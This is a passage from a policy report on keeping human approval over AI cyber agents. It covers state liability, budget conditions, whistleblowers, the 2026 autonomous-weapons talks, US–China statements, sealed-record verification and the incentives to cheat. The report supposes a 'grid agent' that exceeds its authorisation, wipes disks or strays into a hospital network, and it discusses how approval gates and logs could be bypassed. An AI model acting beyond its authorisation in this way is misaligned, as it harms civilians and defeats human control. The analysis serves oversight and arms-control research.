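The wording is seriously flawed, though, because it covers only harm within the authorisation. If the agent left the approved server and disabled another one, the state could argue that the clause didn't apply, although Article 7 would already make the state responsible. A treaty with this wording could therefore be weaker than existing law when an agent attacks without approval. A state would also benefit from giving a narrow authorisation to an agent that it knew might ignore the limits.

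The exception is also hard to make sense of. An action within the authorisation will usually be within the programmed limits too, so the state could seldom prove that the agent exceeded those limits. It might succeed if the authorisation allowed any method, the engineers had programmed the agent to close one program, and the agent wiped the disks anyway. But the clinic suffers the same harm whether or not the agent malfunctioned. It would be simpler to drop the exception and make the state liable for all harm from a cyber system it deploys, inside or outside the authorisation.

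Even then, the clinic's government would have to prove which state had attacked. Nayak and colleagues leave this problem open, but add that a workable system would have to exclude claims based on classified evidence that the accused state can't test. Excluding them would be fair to the accused state, but a government that traced the attack through a secret source would have to reveal the source or drop the claim.

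### Conditions on the department's money

Congress can also put conditions on the money it gives the Department of Defense. The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) draft spending bill for fiscal 2027 uses clauses beginning "Provided, That" to direct how the department spends particular sums. Another section limits the use of funds for contracts awarded without competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

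A similar clause could forbid spending on any AI agent that can attack without a signed approval, or withhold part of a budget until an inspector confirms that the logs work. Withholding part of the budget is the more credible threat, because Congress, like an AI supplier, would hesitate to cut off an agent that also defends the grid.

The condition has to apply to the budget that funds the system it is meant to control. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the bill would add $3 billion for the department's autonomous systems group to develop and buy drones. A condition on that money could cover drones that select their own targets, but not an AI agent used by a cyber unit. It also would not cover money from other sources, and the administration had asked for $350 billion outside the annual bill. Annual conditions also have to be renewed, and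 this bill was still a committee draft in November.

A penalty can target officials without disrupting the mission. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's defence policy bill restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The same restriction could apply to senior officials until the department produced a working log. Spending money despite a ban can also violate the Antideficiency Act, which allows discipline and, for deliberate violations, prison, although prosecutions are practically unknown.

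### Has anyone been punished?

There appears to be no publicly known case of a state punishing its own officer for launching an offensive cyber operation without approval. Foreign governments have charged some of the people behind state attacks. In 2020, for example, the United States indicted Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya, malware that caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. But these officers were presumably doing what their government wanted. In the eleven state operations that Nayak and colleagues examined, there was almost no compensation and there were almost no legal consequences, even though investigators had attributed the attacks fairly confidently.

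Secrecy makes the lack of cases hard to interpret. Officers may rarely break the rules, nobody may notice when they do, or their superiors may punish them in secret. A secret punishment may deter colleagues who hear about it, but it gives the clinic's government no reason to believe that anyone was punished.

Records may also be getting harder for Congress to obtain. Defense Daily's *No Path To Defense Reconciliation, Including GOP’s $350 Billion, Coons Says* mentions that President Trump has directed federal contractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress asks for information about their work. If a committee requested a hacking company's log, the administration might learn of the request before the committee received any documents.

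A government could publish more without revealing its targets. Each year it could report the number of operations that inspectors checked against their approvals, the number that went beyond those approvals, and the number of people disciplined as a result. If inspectors found 12 breaches and nobody was disciplined, legislators could ask why.

### People who report breaches

If nobody logged an operation, the only evidence may be the account of a colleague who saw it. US law forbids retaliation against members of the armed forces who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, and Schiff's bill would protect people who report misuse of military AI. But a cyber officer who copies a secret approval to prove a breach risks prosecution for mishandling it. The log can reduce this risk, because the officer could instead give a cleared inspector the entry number to look up. If there was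 no entry, the officer could give the date and the machine used, and the inspector could request the connection data.

Officers should also have a reason to report their own mistakes. The penalty for hiding a breach has to be much heavier than the penalty for reporting it, because a hidden breach may never be discovered. A unit could require only retraining for an officer who reports a breach within the hour, and dismiss one who alters the log. Early reporting also matters to the clinic, because the unit may still have access to the server and be able to switch it back on.

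## Agreements between states and how compliance could be checked

A government that requires human authorisation for its cyber operations will want to know whether its rivals do too. No treaty in force requires such authorisation. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which come closest to such a requirement, ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to keep working for two more years.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

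The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict lethal autonomous weapons. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

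Under the compromise, government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". In 2028 the experts are due to recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, a set of voluntary guidelines, or take some other legal form. Decisions still require consensus, so the states that prevented a treaty mandate in 2026 can also block a treaty in 2028.

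Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the missed opportunity, the Turkish outlet Anews reports. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. It reminded states that 163 of them had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. The General Assembly decides by vote, so a majority could start negotiations there without American or Russian consent. However, a treaty wouldn't bind states that refused to join it.

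Opponents of new rules consider existing humanitarian law adequate. That law applies to autonomous weapons and requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions, but it doesn't expressly require a person to approve each attack. The United States and Russia had already got a human check of targets removed from the draft text in September, so they object to more than the instrument's legal form.

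The talks probably don't cover the grid agent. According to Anews, the weapons under discussion select targets using sensor data and predefined target characteristics. Although an agent that chooses which foreign server to disable also selects its own target, disabling a server is not normally lethal, the convention concerns conventional weapons, and press accounts of the conference don't mention cyber operations. The experts could define the scope more widely, but that seems unlikely while the United States excludes cyber capabilities from its own directive on autonomous weapons and can veto the result.

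### What the United States and China have said

President Biden and President Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

Even this was hard to get. At talks in Switzerland earlier that year, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

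The Lima statement doesn't say how either state would keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, or how it would show that it had done so. The statement covers only that decision, so it doesn't rule out an AI agent breaking into the computers that warn a president of incoming missiles.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a new AI dialogue and a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

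After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent went further. He told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

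Bessent's sentence would hardly restrain the grid agent. Shutting down one server for six hours is not a "major" operation in the ordinary sense of the word. Even in a major operation, a commander who signed a thirty-day approval and went home would have been "involved". The agreement is oral, only one side has described it publicly, and it doesn't define which decisions stay with humans. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without such limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure.

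Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also signed a joint declaration in Shenzhen. It repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As reported, the declaration did not extend the Lima statement to Russia.

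The incident channel may be more useful than any of these statements. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested that the two governments could notify each other if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country, or if an accidental AI-driven attack shut down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

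Suppose the grid agent strayed into a Chinese hospital's network and caused an outage. A call within the hour could stop Beijing from treating the outage as the start of an attack. But the caller would have to admit to an operation that the unit wanted to keep secret. Chinese officials might also doubt the explanation, because a state that had attacked deliberately could blame a faulty agent too.

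### Voluntary rules on military AI and cyber operations

In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than fifty states have endorsed. It covers military AI in general, so cyber agents arguably fall within it. Endorsing states say that senior officials will oversee the most consequential uses and that systems can be switched off if they behave in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't commit states to having a person approve each attack. Neither China nor Russia was among its early supporters. A February 2023 draft called for human control of decisions on nuclear use, but the version states endorsed that November omitted this.

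States discuss their conduct in cyberspace in a separate UN process. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms, and the General Assembly called on all states to follow them. None of the norms requires human authorisation. Under one norm, states should not conduct cyber activity that breaches international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure. The word "intentionally" leaves the same gap as in criminal law when an AI agent, rather than the commander, chose the target.

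Another norm could make a preemptive attack unnecessary. Under this norm, states should respond to appropriate requests to stop harmful activity from their territory that targets another country's critical infrastructure. The UN opened a directory of national contact points in 2024, so the grid unit's government should be able to find someone to call about the foreign server. In 2025 states agreed to replace their temporary working group with a permanent forum. They could start work there on a future rule for AI agents, although that forum also works by consensus.

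### Why a rival cannot see an approval

Suppose the agent disables the foreign server at 02:20. Investigators in the server's country may be able to recover the commands it used, but these would be the same whether or not an officer had authorised the attack. The speed of the attack also proves little. Even if the agent struck two seconds after the server sent a shutdown command to the grid, a commander might have approved exactly that response the week before.

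Inspecting a weapon's software in advance wouldn't prove that the weapon will always wait for a person's authorisation. As with the semi-autonomous weapons described earlier, a single setting may be all that makes it wait. For that reason, Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, considered it virtually impossible to verify that software has no autonomous option.

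Under a 1987 treaty, nuclear inspectors measured neutrons from Soviet warheads to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers can examine the inside of a neural network, but their methods don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Even a perfect method wouldn't show whether a person approved what a model did, because it would show only what the model could do.

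States also resist inspection because it reveals too much. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) identifies this as the main obstacle to arms control in general, because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the monitored state. Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out, the same information can be useful to both an inspector and a spy.

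Compliance is particularly hard to check for cyber operations. A rival that learns which software flaw a cyber tool exploits can repair the flaw and make the tool useless, whereas a missile still works after an inspector has looked at it. According to Euronews (2024), inspections would also give outsiders insight into a state's cyber defences. Inspectors also couldn't count the weapons, since anyone can copy code indefinitely and a deleted program may survive on a backup.

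### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann, both members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed a five-step scheme for checking the human decision without inspecting the weapon's software. It was meant for remotely operated weapons such as armed drones.

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander, who keep them on physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
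2. When the operator gives the order to attack, a sealed device calculates a fingerprint of the last part of this record and adds the time. The inventors call it a "glass box" because every party knows its hardware and software.
3. The state keeps the record. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the fingerprints and check that the boxes are working.
4. The console also sends the fingerprint to a second box on the weapon, which records when it fires. The order must come before the shot.
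5. If there is enough evidence to suspect that a weapon attacked without a human decision, the organisation can ask for the record of that attack. The state discloses the relevant parts, and the organisation checks them against the fingerprint it already holds.

As with the tamper-evident logs described earlier, the state can't secretly change a record after a complaint. An honest state also benefits, because it can disprove a false accusation. Gubrud and Altmann gave this as one reason a state might accept the boxes.

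In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) accepted that checking the weapons themselves might be impractical, and proposed checking for human control in each use of force instead. He was responding to critics at the 2014 Geneva talks who argued that nobody could verify a ban on autonomous weapons. He also suggested that the organisation checking compliance might open a quota of records at random, so that states would know any attack might be reviewed, even one that raised no suspicion.

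The scheme has limits even for drones. Gubrud and Altmann, who devised it, concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Also, if an officer approved every request after three seconds, the records would still show a human making each decision. Gubrud and Altmann tried to prevent this by requiring the commander to judge the target without relying on a machine's assessment, and to hold fire if that was impossible. They thought their measures were enough for a ban on fully autonomous weapons aimed at people and non-strategic military targets, but expected strategic weapons to need stronger measures. They called the scheme a conceptual sketch, and nobody appears to have tested it between rival states.

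### What cyber operations would need

For the grid unit, one glass box could sit at the gate that checks approvals and another at the relay that sends the commands. If the commander signed at 02:12 and the relay sent its first command at 02:20, their records would show that the approval came first. The rule on machine assessments would have to change, since an officer can see a foreign server only through software. The record could instead show that the officer had checked an independent source.

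The unit would want to prove that the commander approved this server as a target until 08:00 without revealing how the agent got in. The box could therefore fingerprint the target, effect, period, signature and method separately, and then fingerprint the whole set. The state could then disclose the first four items and keep the method secret.

Timing is a harder problem because a cyber unit usually wants to stay unknown. When a missile hits a building, the victim often knows who fired it, so a time stamp reveals little. But if the organisation received one fingerprint at 02:12 on a quiet night and the server failed eight minutes later, anyone who saw both events could guess who was responsible. Collecting fingerprints only at inspections would hide the timing only until the inspectors saw the time stamps.

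The box could hide real approvals among blanks by producing a fingerprint every ten minutes, or 144 a day. But a cheating state could fill the blanks with approvals for many likely targets and later disclose whichever one matched an attack its agent had chosen. To discourage this, the organisation could select ten records from each day at random and let the state refuse to open two. A state that had filled a third of the slots would need to refuse three or four on average, so it would soon exceed the limit.

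No system of record fingerprints can establish which state carried out an attack. The organisation can ask for a record only if it knows which state to ask, and the accused state can deny responsibility. Drone wreckage may show that the denial is false, but the victim of a cyber operation may have only a network address that the attacker rented under a false name. Reinhold and Reuter expected AI-enabled autonomy to make attribution harder in *Cyber Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A state that has successfully denied an operation has no reason to open the record and prove that a human approved it.

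Like the unit's own log, the boxes don't record attacks that bypass them. Gubrud and Altmann propose registering every remotely operated weapon, which is feasible for aircraft that need hangars and runways but hardly for software. Sealed records could therefore let a state prove that a human authorised an operation it admits to, but they can't prove that it carried out no others.

### What later research adds

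*Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter, 2023) draws on interviews with experts about whether states can verify limits on cyber weapons. In Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach*, Pleil explains that experts see no chance for verification because it would have to be so intrusive, so states should ban certain actions instead of tools. A human authorisation rule fits that advice because it limits how a state uses its tools. But a rule about actions is easier to verify only if outsiders can see the relevant action. They can see that a hospital has lost power, but not whether a person authorised the attack, because that decision is made inside the attacker's command centre.

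Research on verifying AI agreements is more hopeful but concerns a different problem. Baker (2023) studied nuclear inspections in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and concluded that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties could be reduced to levels that nuclear arms control had managed. He was mainly considering AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips.

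Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked out how states could check such activity. They describe six largely independent layers:

- security features built into AI chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
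- ordinary intelligence work.

The layers that depend on people need little new technology and could start soonest. States will probably be able to evade the technical layers until researchers solve several open problems.

Baker and colleagues limit their scope to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. An attack by an AI agent uses far less computing power, as the low cost of the runs on AISI's hardest range suggests. If sensors at a data centre with 10,000 chips were accurate to 1 per cent, 100 chips, probably more than one agent needs, could do undeclared work within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the sensors could miss small uses, and that whistleblowers and interviews would be less reliable because few people would need to know about such uses. They think that chip features and data taps might detect small uses of the most advanced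 models. Even then, the taps would show that a model was running but could not show whether an officer had approved its target.

On-site inspection is the most practical method today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites research that found the most demanding level of AI auditing, designed to detect active deception, isn't yet feasible. Deception is the relevant threat here. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks.

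Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits on military AI. They favour starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. For human authorisation, two rivals could publish their approval rules, describe how they train approving officers, or demonstrate on a practice network a gate that blocks an operation until a human approves it. A demonstration would not prove anything about real operations, but it would show that the state had built a working gate, without revealing any targets.

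### The incentive to cheat

Suppose states A and B have promised to require human authorisation, and each can secretly drop the requirement. The points below are invented and show how good each outcome is for each state in one year.

| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| A drops the rule | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If B keeps the rule, A gets 4 points by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops the rule, A gets 2 points by dropping it too and 1 by keeping it. Whatever B does, A gains a point by dropping the rule, and the same is true of B. Both therefore drop it and get 2 points each, although they could have had 3 each if both had kept it.

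#### Detection and reciprocity

The states face this choice every year, which changes the calculation. Suppose B keeps the rule until it discovers that A has dropped it, and then drops it for good. A gains one point for each year it cheats undiscovered and loses one for every year afterwards. Let *w* be the value A puts on a point next year compared with a point now. Cheating doesn't pay if

yearly chance of discovery ≥ (1 − *w*) ÷ *w*

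If A values a point next year at 0.9 of a point this year, a chance of detection of about 11 per cent is enough to deter it. Detection can therefore be quite poor and still deter a patient government. A defector or an intercepted message might provide that chance even if inspectors do not.

A government that expects a war within months cares much less about next year. If it values a point next year half as much as a point this year, the required chance is 100 per cent. So reciprocity restrains governments least in a crisis, when they are most tempted to strike first.

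Reciprocity also breaks down if B blames A for something A didn't do. Suppose a criminal gang's agent shuts down a hospital in B, and B concludes that A has dropped the rule. B then drops it too, leaving both worse off. Sealed records could help if A admitted to an operation and could use them to show that a person had approved it. They would help less if A had to prove that it wasn't involved.

The size of the gain from cheating also matters. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that some arms control treaties rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable, whereas a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly offers no comparable reason for restraint. If A valued a year of cheating at ten points, then at a *w* of 0.9 it wouldn't be deterred even if it were certain to be discovered after one year.

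A state probably gives up much less by requiring human authorisation than by limiting how capable its AI may become, because an approval adds little time to a long operation. But governments act on what they believe, and those that believe speed decides wars may disagree.

#### Fear of accidental war

A state that removes human authorisation also endangers itself. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, warn that autonomous systems on opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and escalate a crisis. Suppose each state that drops the rule adds a 2 per cent yearly chance of a war that neither wants, and such a war would cost each of them 100 points. Each state that drops the rule then costs both of them 2 points a year on average. A's results become:

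- both keep the rule: 3
- only A drops it: 4 − 2 = 2
- only B drops it: 1 − 2 = −1
- both drop it: 2 − 4 = −2

State A now does better by keeping the rule whatever State B does, even if nobody can detect cheating. The United States put coded locks on its own nuclear weapons for a similar reason, without waiting for a treaty.

The result depends on the 2 per cent figure. Below 1 per cent, cheating becomes the better choice again, and nobody knows the true figure. Liao told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Without them, a leader can easily assume that the risk is small.

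The United States and China may have been able to agree in 2024 on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons because both believed they had little to gain from letting a machine launch one and could suffer catastrophic losses. Mistakenly shutting down a foreign server seems much less serious, unless the server belongs to a military early-warning network.
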